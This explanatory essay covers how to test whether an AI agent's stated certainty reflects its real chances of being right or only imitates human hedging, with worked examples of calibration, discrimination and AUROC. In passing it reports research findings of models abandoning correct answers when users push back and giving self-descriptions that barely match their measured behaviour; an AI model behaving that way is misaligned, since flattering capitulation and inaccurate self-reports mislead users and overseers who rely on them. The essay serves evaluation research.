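# Testing Whether an AI Agent's Stated Certainty Is More Than Imitation

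## What the test asks, and why an agent's word is not enough

AI agents often say how certain they are about what they produce, with remarks such as "I'm fairly sure", "90%", or "I don't know". People rely on these remarks when they decide which answers to check, but it is less clear where the remarks come from. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue text, which lets it answer questions and carry out tasks in words. Something in the agent may track how likely it is to be right, or the agent may make these remarks only because people write that way.

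Suppose two agents, A and B, answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 70 right and says "I'm fairly sure" 60 times. A is right 90% of the time when it says this (54 of 60) and 40% of the time when it doesn't (16 of 40). B is right 70% of the time whether it says it (42 of 60) or not (28 of 40). Someone who read a single answer from each could not tell the agents apart, but the full set of answers shows that only A's remark helps predict whether an answer is right.

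The test is to ask an agent many questions with known answers, have it state its certainty each time, and check whether it states more certainty when it is right than when it is wrong. Those who use the test treat a correlation between stated certainty and correctness as evidence against imitation. Determining how much imitation the correlation rules out is a separate, harder problem.

### The basic terms

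*Stated certainty* is the probability, rating or phrase an agent gives to show how likely its answer is to be right. Papers often call it verbal confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares three forms of it: the choice between "is" and "might", a score from 1 to 5, and a plain "I don't know".

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. A and B have the same accuracy, so we cannot use it to tell which of them has any sense of its own reliability. A model's behaviour and its reports on that behaviour can also improve at different times during training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned a behaviour long before their descriptions of it became faithful.

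*Calibration* is how closely stated certainty matches the frequency of success. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% certainty. *Discrimination* is how well stated certainty separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Both have standard formulas. Suppose B drops its phrase and states "70%" after every answer. It is now perfectly calibrated, but its stated certainty doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Suppose A states 99% where it used to say "fairly sure" and 95% everywhere else. It is now poorly calibrated, since only 40% of its "95%" answers are right, but it separates right from wrong exactly as well as before. Discrimination is better evidence of whether something in the agent tracks its chances on a particular question, because an agent that has learned only its average score can be calibrated by repeating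 that number.

Good discrimination doesn't show what information the agent is using to judge its certainty. A *question cue* is a feature of the question, such as its topic or apparent difficulty, from which anyone could guess whether the agent will succeed. For example, anyone could guess that the agent is more likely to know the capital of France than the birthplace of a minor Victorian botanist. An *own-state signal* is information about the agent's likely success that is in its own processing and that nobody could get from the question. Suppose the agent is asked for the birthplaces of two equally obscure botanists. Its training text covered one of them well, so it strongly favors one town, but for the other botanist it gives several towns similar probabilities. Nobody could tell this from the wording of the questions. If the agent says it is "fairly sure" about the first botanist but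 not the second, it is using information about itself.

This is close to what people usually mean by introspection, which *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes as access to one's current state of mind that outside observers lack. Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything like it, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results so far mixed.

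### Why the words prove little

When people write, they hesitate, attribute claims to a source to avoid vouching for them, and admit the limits of what they know. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counts all of these among the ways writers express certainty and uncertainty. A model that learns to continue human text would learn where people put "I think" and "without question", whether or not anything inside it tracked how likely it was to be right. We should therefore expect suitably placed hedges in either case.

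Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, want to know whether AI systems might have conscious experiences, desires or pains, states that could make a system matter morally for its own sake. We learn about such states in people mainly by asking them, but Perez and Long argue that asking current language models tells us little, because their answers often reflect only what humans would say. The training text contains people's reports of pain and desire, conversations about consciousness, and papers on whether AI could have it. Later in training, human raters may reward some self-reports and penalise others. An output of "I want a glass of water" is then poor evidence of thirst. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, makes the same complaint about introspective answers in general, because a model can assemble convincing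 ones from memorised text.

There is some direct evidence that merely wording a prompt confidently affects language models. *Navigating the Grey Area* added expressions of certainty and doubt to prompts and found that models were less accurate with high certainty than with low certainty. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports swings in accuracy of more than 80% from markers such as "I'm sure" and "Wikipedia says", and repeats the conclusion that models' stated confidence comes from mimicking the language of their training data. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the experiment, which tested how models respond to other people's expressions of confidence and not how they come to produce their own.

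In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), Xia, Schoenegger and Roth studied which training texts influence a model's stated confidence. They had models answer a question and then give the probability that the answer was correct. They searched the training data for ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the reply. They then estimated which texts had more influence on the stated probability by comparing how training on each text would change the model with how training on the finished exchange would change it. For OLMo2-7B, a model whose training data is public, the texts related to the question and answer were more often the stronger influence, by a ratio of 1.42. For the larger OLMo2-13B the ratio was 0.78, meaning that generic text about confidence was more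 often the stronger influence.

Xia and colleagues infer that a model may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Their evidence is only suggestive, because their search relies on shared words and, as they acknowledge, estimates of a single text's influence are noisy. A low ratio also does not make the stated number a bad one, since a model could learn to give percentages from irrelevant text and still give higher percentages when it is right.

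A broader study of self-description gives more reason for caution. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behaved across nine evaluations and asked each model to predict its own rates. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so in any school or university subject, but its measured rate varied by subject. Across all the evaluations, the predictions models made from a description of the situation correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04. When they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was higher, at 0.16. These were forecasts about whole classes of situation, and a model that has just produced an answer may have more information to use. Still, a model's fluent first-person account can evidently contain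 almost no information about that particular model.

### What makes something a mimic

Sceptics about AI often say that language models merely imitate. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) try to define this charge precisely, starting with an example from biology. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern, so predators avoid them too. The viceroy is the mimic, the monarch is the "model" (a biologist's term, unrelated to language models), and the predator is the receiver. On a monarch, the pattern indicates toxicity. The viceroy has its pattern because of how predators react to the resemblance, and its own toxicity, if any, is not part of the explanation.

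Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post, *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), defines a mimic as something with a superficial feature "selected or designed to resemble" a superficial feature of a model entity. The resemblance serves to produce a reaction in a receiver who takes the model entity's feature as a sign of something underneath. For example, a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic, because the word indicates an intention to greet when people say it, and the toy has no such intention.

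According to Schwitzgebel and Pober, language models qualify too, at least as far as pretraining goes, when a model learns to match human text. A model asked for the capital of California outputs "Sacramento" because that is what people have written. Had people written something else, the output would be different even if the world were the same. We can infer that a person who gives the answer knows it, but we need some further argument to infer that the model does. The same worry applies to "I'm fairly sure". A human who writes this usually has a sense of being right, and the reader takes the words to indicate that sense, but an agent may output them only because they match human text.

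People also learn to express confidence by copying other people, and this does not make their reports defective. Schwitzgebel and Pober give the example of a child who hears an adult call an object a "blicket" and repeats the word. The child is imitating, but what explains the child's utterance is that the child now knows the thing is a blicket. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) even argues that an AI system has to imitate human usage to some degree if people are to understand and trust its expressions of uncertainty. Imitation becomes a problem when the resemblance to human usage explains the report and the state the report describes plays no part in producing it.

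This argument is about consciousness. Where there is mimicry, the outward feature is not normally enough to infer the underlying one. An important range of AI systems mimic the outward signs of consciousness, so we cannot infer from those signs that these systems are conscious. This does not prove that they lack consciousness, because a mimic may also have the underlying feature, as a viceroy might turn out to be toxic to some predator. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel gives the example of a zoo whose keepers care only about pleasing naive visitors, so the striped animal in the enclosure may be a painted mule. A visitor who knows about the keepers should stop being sure that the animal is a zebra, but still doesn't know that it is a mule.

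The argument also does not cover every AI system. A calculator tracks arithmetic, not the behaviour of people who do sums. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, learned from winning and losing games against itself. Language models now also receive training that rewards correct answers. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that, to that extent, these models are no longer pure mimics, but they think pretraining still best explains the humanlike output. If developers reward an agent for stating high certainty when it is right and low certainty when it is wrong, resemblance to human talk no longer fully explains the certainty it states.

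When a system is a mimic, the burden of proof falls on whoever believes it has the underlying feature. They have to argue for the feature directly or show that the mimic could not produce the outward sign without it. According to the 2024 post, any such argument about consciousness is likely to remain highly contentious for the foreseeable future. An argument about certainty has better prospects.

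### Reports that somebody can mark

Suppose an agent says it is 90% certain that a bridge opened in 1912. The date can be checked against records. One wrong answer at 90% shows nothing, since an agent that states its certainty accurately would still be wrong one time in ten, but several hundred answers show whether the agent is right more often when it states higher certainty. Repetition does not help with "I am in pain", because nobody has a record of when the agent was really in pain. One could look inside the system for a state that should accompany pain, and Perez and Long mention a drop in predicted reward as a possible sign of suffering. They add that present theories of such states are too unspecific and uncertain to settle which internal signs to look for.

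Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss two cases on either side of this line. In one, a language model describes the process behind its own "creative" writing, and they deny that this is introspection. In the other, a model correctly infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is. They accept this as a minimal example of introspection, presumably without conscious experience. Whoever runs the model sets the temperature and can check the report against it, but has no comparable fact for checking the account of the writing process.

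Perez and Long propose training models to answer many questions about themselves whose answers people know or could find out, such as whether the model can access the internet, what kinds of input it takes, whether it knows the answer to some question, and how much it would wager on its last decision being correct. They would leave whole categories of question out of the training and check whether the model gets those right as well. They would ask about pain, desire and consciousness only after that check, using many wordings and leading questions in both directions.

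They also want to prevent the model from answering correctly without looking inward. They propose that developers keep text describing the system out of its training data, and stop it from generating a large batch of answers and working out its competence from those. As a control, another version of the model would learn to answer "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" Any difference in what the two versions later report about pain or consciousness would then point to the training in self-knowledge as the cause.

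The argument is weakest where it moves from questions people can check to questions they can't. Perez and Long hope that a model which correctly applies "uncertainty" to itself will go on to apply "pain" correctly, but they say they are not confident that self-reports can become reliable enough. Habits from earlier training could survive in exactly the answers that nobody can correct. A good record on certainty would therefore support a report of pain only if the same capacity produced both, and comparing stated certainty with accuracy does not test that.

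Even when an agent reports its certainty, the answer key can only be used to check the answer, not the internal state behind the stated number. Perez and Long think that a model which states its confidence accurately is probably assessing the strength of its internal evidence, estimating how well it does on inputs of that kind, or both. The strength of its internal evidence is a signal from the model's own state, but estimating how well it does on a kind of input may require only cues in the question. Agent A's 54 right answers out of 60 are compatible with either explanation.

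## Choosing the questions and asking for certainty

Agent A's record of 54 right answers out of 60 could have been better or worse with different questions or a different way of asking for its certainty. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) illustrate many of these choices in a small study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They put 100 questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia collection, to two language models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a short answer and a confidence score in the same reply.

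### The questions

The test compares certainty with correctness, so it needs an accurate answer key. Meyer and colleagues first had a program compare the answers with TriviaQA's lists of accepted answers, and then read every answer the program marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. The program had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, and one key listed the tennis player Jimmy Connors as having won ten Grand Slam titles when he won eight. Meyer and colleagues also dropped a question about the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed. On the remaining 99 questions, DeepSeek's accuracy was 90.9%, up from 86%, and Sonnet's was 91.9%, up from 88%.

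Even a few such errors can badly distort the results, because an agent that was rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the key wrongly rejects it. Meyer and colleagues' audit could only correct right answers that had been marked wrong, since they did not check the answers that the program had marked right. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) re-examined answers that a similar program had graded, and found both right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right. The program had rejected (1+√5)/2 where the key had "golden ratio", and accepted 2.7141 where the key had 2.7183. Of the 168 answers it marked wrong, 83 were right.

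The question set must also produce enough wrong answers. After the audit, DeepSeek had nine and Sonnet eight. Meyer and colleagues measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher certainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. Each of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers therefore accounts for a ninth of its score, and giving one of them the highest certainty instead of the lowest would lower the AUROC by about 0.11.

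Cacioli calculates how many errors are needed to show that a model stays confident on more than 90% of its errors. It takes 35 errors if the model is confident on all of them, and 139 if it is confident on 95%. A model that is right 92% of the time would need about 440 questions to make 35 errors, and more than 1,700 to make 139. Testers should therefore choose the number of questions based on how many errors they expect.

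How hard a question is depends on the agent. In *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), six older open models got between 44% and 75% of TriviaQA questions right, while both of Meyer and colleagues' models got over 90%. The question set needs a spread of difficulty, because if the agent is almost always right or almost always wrong, there is little variation in its accuracy for its certainty to track. But a wide spread makes the test easier to pass using only cues in the questions, so it helps to include groups of questions that look equally hard and that the agent sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

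Finally, the agent should not have memorised the questions. TriviaQA has been public since 2017, and Meyer and colleagues did not check whether their models had seen it in training. An agent that has memorised a question and its answer will probably be both right and certain. This raises the correlation without showing how the agent behaves when it half-remembers something or has to work it out. Newly written questions reduce the problem. The training text may contain the facts, and must do so for a test of recall, but it should not contain the test questions.

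### Number, label or prose

Most testers ask for a number from 0 to 100. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prompts for an integer "based on how likely your answer is to be correct" and explains what 0, 70 and 100 mean. A number defined this way is a probability, so testers can compare it directly with how often the agent is right.

Models use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. The models seem to have picked up their preference for round numbers from human text. But the reports separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88, so reports can be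 imitative in form and still be informative.

A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better for every model that Dai and Wang tried. They use a ratio that compares how well a model's certainty separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model does the task. This ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Unusual scales worked badly. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 3 and 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside that range.

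An agent can state its certainty by choosing a labelled class instead of giving a number. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models chose between ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. Without such ranges, the tester has to decide what probability "likely" stands for, and the agent may have used the word differently. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tried both ten phrases and a rating from 1 to 10, but used the numerical rating in its main experiments, citing earlier evidence that such ratings are better calibrated.

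Free prose is closest to what people read when they use an agent, but it is the hardest format to score. A person or another model has to decide whether "I'm fairly sure" expresses more certainty than "I believe", and that judgment introduces errors. Prose is also where an agent can most easily mimic certainty. But a tester who wants to know about an agent's spontaneous remarks has to test those remarks, because an agent that gives good numerical estimates of its certainty on request could still hedge more or less at random in conversation.

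### When to ask

An agent that states its certainty before answering can draw on the question and whatever processing it triggers, but not on a finished answer. An agent that states its certainty afterwards can also check the answer, just as it could check anyone else's. Liu and colleagues tried both, using the scores to predict whether a model's TriviaQA answer was right. For four of the six models, the predictions were more accurate when the answer was available. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 78.9% with the answer and 69.9% without it, which is the same as predicting "right" every time.

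The tester can ask for certainty in the same reply as the answer, as Meyer and colleagues did, or separately. If it is in the same reply, the agent can base its stated certainty on everything it has just written, including any reasoning. But an agent asked for both at once may answer differently, for example by giving a vaguer answer that is more likely to be correct.

When a separate request asks the agent how certain it is, the information the agent can use depends on how much of the conversation the request includes. A typical language model processes text from left to right, and its internal state at each word depends only on the text up to that word. If the request includes the whole conversation, the model still has access to the states it had while answering. If the request includes only the question and the answer, as in *Causal Evidence*, the model loses any reasoning in between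 and has to assess the answer afresh. On a long task, one can also ask along the way, which brings further complications.

A tester who asks for certainty in a separate request can also hide whose answer it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same multiple-choice answer once as the model's own and once as the user's, and asks for a certainty percentage each time. The answer is the same both times, so any change in the percentage is due to who supposedly gave the answer.

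### Two substitutes for asking

Another way to measure confidence is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and look at the probabilities it gives to the two words before it outputs either. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False". If the model gives "True" 0.6 and "False" 0.2, its confidence is 0.75. This measure, called P(True), doesn't ask the model for a number, so it avoids the habit of stating round ones, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Meyer and colleagues had no such access, and what they call P(True) is a number that the model reported in a second call.

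The other substitute is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. If 12 of 16 answers agree with the one under test, that answer scores 0.75. This assumes that a model's answers vary more when it is less certain, which isn't always true, and a model with a firm misconception will keep giving the same wrong answer.

Meyer and colleagues compared stated certainty with agreement among three further answers. Stated certainty separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. On four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further answers repeated the mistake. When certainty was reported in a second call, the AUROC was 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Sonnet, so neither way of asking was better for both models. With so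 few wrong answers, differences of that size are weak evidence.

Matta and colleagues found the reverse. They gave a Qwen reasoning model 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Agreement among 16 answers had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.596 for P(True) and 0.559 for stated certainty. Stated certainty was barely above chance because the model gave near-certainty for almost every answer. The results may disagree because three further answers allow only four possible scores, so many right and wrong answers tie, or because the models and questions were different.

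Agreement between repeated answers can't replace stated certainty in a test for mimicry, because the tester measures it rather than the agent reporting it. An agent could give five different answers to a question and say "95%" after each. Comparing the two is still useful. In Matta and colleagues' experiment, the model's behaviour contained information about its reliability that its reports mostly left out.

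### What asking does to the answer

An agent that registers how likely it is to be right should give about the same number no matter how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues checked this by keeping each answer fixed and asking again in two ways. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability that it was incorrect. The scores differed from those of the earlier second call by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If someone trusted answers that scored at least 0.8 and checked the rest, the change of prompt would have altered that decision for four to nine of the 99 answers (4% to 9%).

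These figures do not apply to the certainty stated along with the answer, because Meyer and colleagues did not reword that request. Some of the movement for Sonnet may also be random, since its replies can vary even with the same prompt. Meyer and colleagues did not repeat an identical prompt to measure that variation.

Other studies also find that wording matters. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the request, varying the scale, the key term ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and the use of verbal labels. Stated certainty scored 0.913 on the paper's stability index across these versions, compared with 0.986 when the rewording left the certainty request unchanged. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) compared 17 prompts on models of that year. Small models improved most when the prompt simply asked for the probability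 of being correct. Large models did best when the prompt also included a longer explanation and five examples, which brought their stated certainty to within 7 percentage points of their accuracy on average.

Asking might also disturb the internal state the tester wants to measure. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) studied four affective states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each state, Martorell trained a probe on contrasting responses, such as happy and sad ones. A probe is a formula that estimates the state from the model's internal activity. The models then had ten-turn conversations with a simulated user and were asked to rate, for example, how happy they were from 0 to 9.

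The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that ratings tracked the probe's reading from before the question. A later version, titled *Don't Ask*, found that the ratings mostly reflected the state after the question. The rating question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question shifted it about as much, so the shift does not seem to depend on the question's topic. Martorell concludes that nobody should use a self-report to measure a state unless the report has been shown to track that state as it was before the question.

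Martorell did not test certainty, so it is unclear how far this carries over to it. The models were also fairly small, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and each state had only one rating question. Even if certainty behaves the same way, the basic test still works when the request comes after the answer, because the answer and the answer key are already fixed. Numbers that separate right answers from wrong ones are informative even if the request disturbed something in the model. But we could no longer infer that the agent was in the reported state while it was answering.

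### Unreadable replies and a protocol

Some replies contain no usable statement of certainty because the agent declines to answer, reaches the length limit, leaves out the number or gives one that is off the scale. Many testers drop these replies. Yang and colleagues dropped replies they couldn't parse and left out whole families of models that did not follow the format. Matta and colleagues excluded refusals and answers that hit the length limit.

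Dropping incomplete replies is harmless only if they resemble the others, and often they won't. Suppose an agent answers 200 questions, gets 140 right, and has to add "sure" or "unsure" each time. It says "sure" on 112 of the right answers and "unsure" on 28. Of the 60 wrong answers, 6 come with "sure", 24 come with "unsure", and 30 break off before giving either. If we drop those 30, the AUROC is 0.80 and accuracy appears to be 82% instead of 70%. The AUROC for the full set would be 0.60 if the agent would have said "sure" on all 30 and 0.85 if it would have said "unsure", and we can't determine from the readable replies which it would have said.

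Filling in missing scores can be just as bad. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), which covers 33 models, a program had entered 50 for 980 of one model's 1,500 scores. This gave an AUROC of 0.530, whereas the 518 usable replies give 0.800. *Screen Before You Interpret*, also by Cacioli, corrects another case, in which software had recorded 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1 as confident wrong answers. This made the model look more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

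It is tempting to settle such matters after seeing which rule gives the nicer result. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) avoids this by registering its checks in advance, including a rule that returns "insufficient" when there are too few cases of some kind. Cacioli changed several rules after seeing the data and therefore presents the resulting verdicts as provisional. A tester could write down the following before starting:

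1. Run a pilot on separate questions to estimate accuracy, then choose enough questions to expect at least 35 wrong answers, and preferably more than 100.
2. Fix the model version, its settings, the exact prompt and the point at which it asks for certainty. Add two equivalent prompts and one repeat of the main prompt, and report the results of all of them.
3. Put some of the questions to the agent without asking for certainty, to see whether the request changes its accuracy.
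4. List the accepted answers. Have someone who can't see the stated certainty check every answer marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right, and settle disputed keys at this stage.
5. Define a readable reply, including what happens to numbers off the scale. Allow one retry with fixed wording, then record the reply as declined, cut off or missing a number. Never enter a default.
6. Report how many replies are missing among right and among wrong answers. Give the score for the readable replies, together with the lowest and highest scores that the missing ones could have produced. Count refusals separately, since they contain no answer to be certain about.

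## Scoring how well certainty tracks accuracy

A tester who follows this protocol records the certainty the agent stated for each answer and whether the answer was right. Testers usually summarise these results with expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score or AUROC. These scores can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, as a small example shows.

Suppose two new agents, C and D, each answer ten questions and get seven right. C states 70% certainty every time. D states 95% on seven answers, six of which are right, and 80% on the other three, one of which is right.

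### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

ECE is the average gap between stated certainty and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar certainty, known as bins, and adds up the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average certainty|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin, and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

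All of C's answers fall into one bin, where certainty and accuracy are both 70%, so its ECE is 0. D's answers fall into two bins. At 95% certainty, D is right on six answers out of seven, or 85.7%, a gap of 0.093. At 80% certainty, it is right on one out of three, a gap of 0.467. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives D an ECE of 0.7 × 0.093 + 0.3 × 0.467 = 0.205.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with stated certainty on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one bar or point for each bin. A perfectly calibrated agent's points all lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. C has a single point, on the diagonal at 70%. D has two points, both below the diagonal, but the one at 95% is much higher than the one at 80% because D is right more often when it states more certainty. Steyvers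 and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, show a real case like D. GPT-3.5 was overconfident on multiple-choice questions, yet its AUROC was 0.778.

It helps to write the number of answers beside each point, since D's lower point rests on only three. The choice of bins also affects the score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the usual reference for ECE, divides the scale into bins of equal width. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) also describes bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose an agent is right on eight of ten answers at 60% and on six of ten at 80%. Its ECE is 0.2 with separate bins and 0 with one bin for both, because the gaps cancel. When a bin holds few answers, even a well-calibrated agent can appear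 miscalibrated. An agent that states 95% on ten answers cannot be right on nine and a half of them, so its ECE is at least 0.05 even if 95% is the correct probability. Since most models use only a few round numbers, a tester can often give each number its own bin.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

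Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. C's seven right answers add 0.3² = 0.09 each and its three wrong answers add 0.7² = 0.49 each, for an average of 0.21. For D, the six right answers at 95% add 0.0025 each, the wrong one at 95% adds 0.9025, the right one at 80% adds 0.04, and the two wrong ones at 80% add 0.64 each. D's average is 0.224, slightly worse than C's.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the agent states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and the second term is zero only when p equals q.

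As *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions, the score also splits into uncertainty, calibration and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both agents. Calibration is the average squared gap between certainty and accuracy in each bin, which is 0 for C and 0.0714 for D. Resolution, which is subtracted, is the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is 0 for C and 0.0576 for D. D therefore scores 0.21 + 0.0714 − 0.0576 = 0.2238. Its reports separate right answers from wrong ones, but its overconfidence worsens its score slightly more than this separation improves it.

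### AUROC

To compute AUROC, the tester compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher certainty + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. All of C's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. D gives the right answer 95% and the wrong one 80% in 12 pairs, ties in eight, and reverses those figures in one. Counting each tie as half, D's AUROC is 16 out of 21, or about 0.76.

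The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". As *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes, the tester picks a threshold and calculates the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it. For a threshold between 80% and 95%, six sevenths of D's right answers and one third of its wrong ones are above it. The tester draws the curve by plotting these two shares for every threshold, with wrong answers on the horizontal axis. The area under D's curve is again 0.76.

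| Agent | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: 70% every time | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| D: 95% or 80% | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.76 |
| D, with each number replaced by D's accuracy at that number | 0 | 0.152 | 0.76 |

### Why the test needs discrimination

C gets a better ECE and Brier score than D just by repeating its average. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, compares this with a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. D is overconfident, but readers can use its reports to pick out answers that are more likely to be right.

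The last row of the table shows that C's fault is more serious than D's. Someone who has D's record can correct its overconfidence by reading its "95%" as 86% and its "80%" as 33%. No such correction would help with C, which states the same number every time, so the test relies on discrimination.

Training can push a real model towards C's position. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. At the start, the model nearly always stated high confidence, with fewer than 5% of its responses below 50%. This kind of training only adjusts behaviour that the model tries, so the model got little feedback on low numbers. It mostly shifted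 between a few high numbers until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Between one set of mathematics problems and a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

When Wang and colleagues first trained the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved with all five reward-based training methods they tried. A tester who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the original training had already worked.

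Researchers choose between these scores according to what they want to know. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model which inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, and considers AUROC less useful for deployment for that reason. Someone deciding whether to act on a stated 90% needs such answers to be right about 90% of the time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chose AUROC for the same property, because models' stated numbers are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative. AUROC suits the test for mimicry for the same reason. It does change, however, if the inflation pushes many answers up to 100%, because those answers then tie.

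An ordinary correlation coefficient between certainty and correctness is simpler than AUROC, but Fleming and Lau warn that it also changes with the agent's general tendency to state high or low certainty. Two agents could therefore get different coefficients only because one is bolder. AUROC avoids this, but it can still be high because the agent knows which questions are hard, and it has another weakness that psychologists have studied for decades.

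### Allowing for skill at the task

An agent that is better at the task tends to get a higher AUROC, even if it is no better at judging itself. In an extreme case from Fleming and Lau, a person guesses at random on a two-choice task. Half the answers are right by luck, and nothing in the person's mind distinguishes the lucky guesses from the others, so even perfect introspection could not raise the AUROC above 0.5. Wang, Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of ECE and the Brier score in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025). A language model can seem to judge itself well on an easy task and badly on a hard one when only its skill at the task has changed.

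We can calculate the effect using signal detection theory, a model that psychologists developed for perceptual judgments. Suppose an agent has to say whether sentences are positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some internal evidence, which we can represent by a number. It also assumes that the numbers for positive and negative sentences follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, but with a lower mean for negative sentences. The agent answers "positive" when the number is above some cut-off.

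Skill at the task is then the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which is written *d'* and pronounced "d-prime":

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the agent calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If the agent calls 84% of positive sentences and 16% of negative sentences positive, the two positions are about 1 and −1, and their difference, d', is about 2.

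An ideal rater would state more certainty the further the evidence lies from the cut-off. If the rater has no bias towards either answer, the model implies that a d' of 1 gives 69% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.66. A d' of 2 gives 84% and 0.80, and a d' of 3 gives 93% and 0.90. The rater uses its evidence perfectly in all three cases, so the differences in AUROC come entirely from skill at the task.

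To compute *meta-d'*, the tester reverses this calculation and finds the d' that an ideal rater would need to produce the agent's certainty reports. For example, suppose an agent's answers give a d' of 3 but its AUROC is only 0.80. An ideal rater with a d' of 2 would have the same AUROC, so meta-d' is about 2. In practice, software fits meta-d' to the whole pattern of reports, not just the AUROC.

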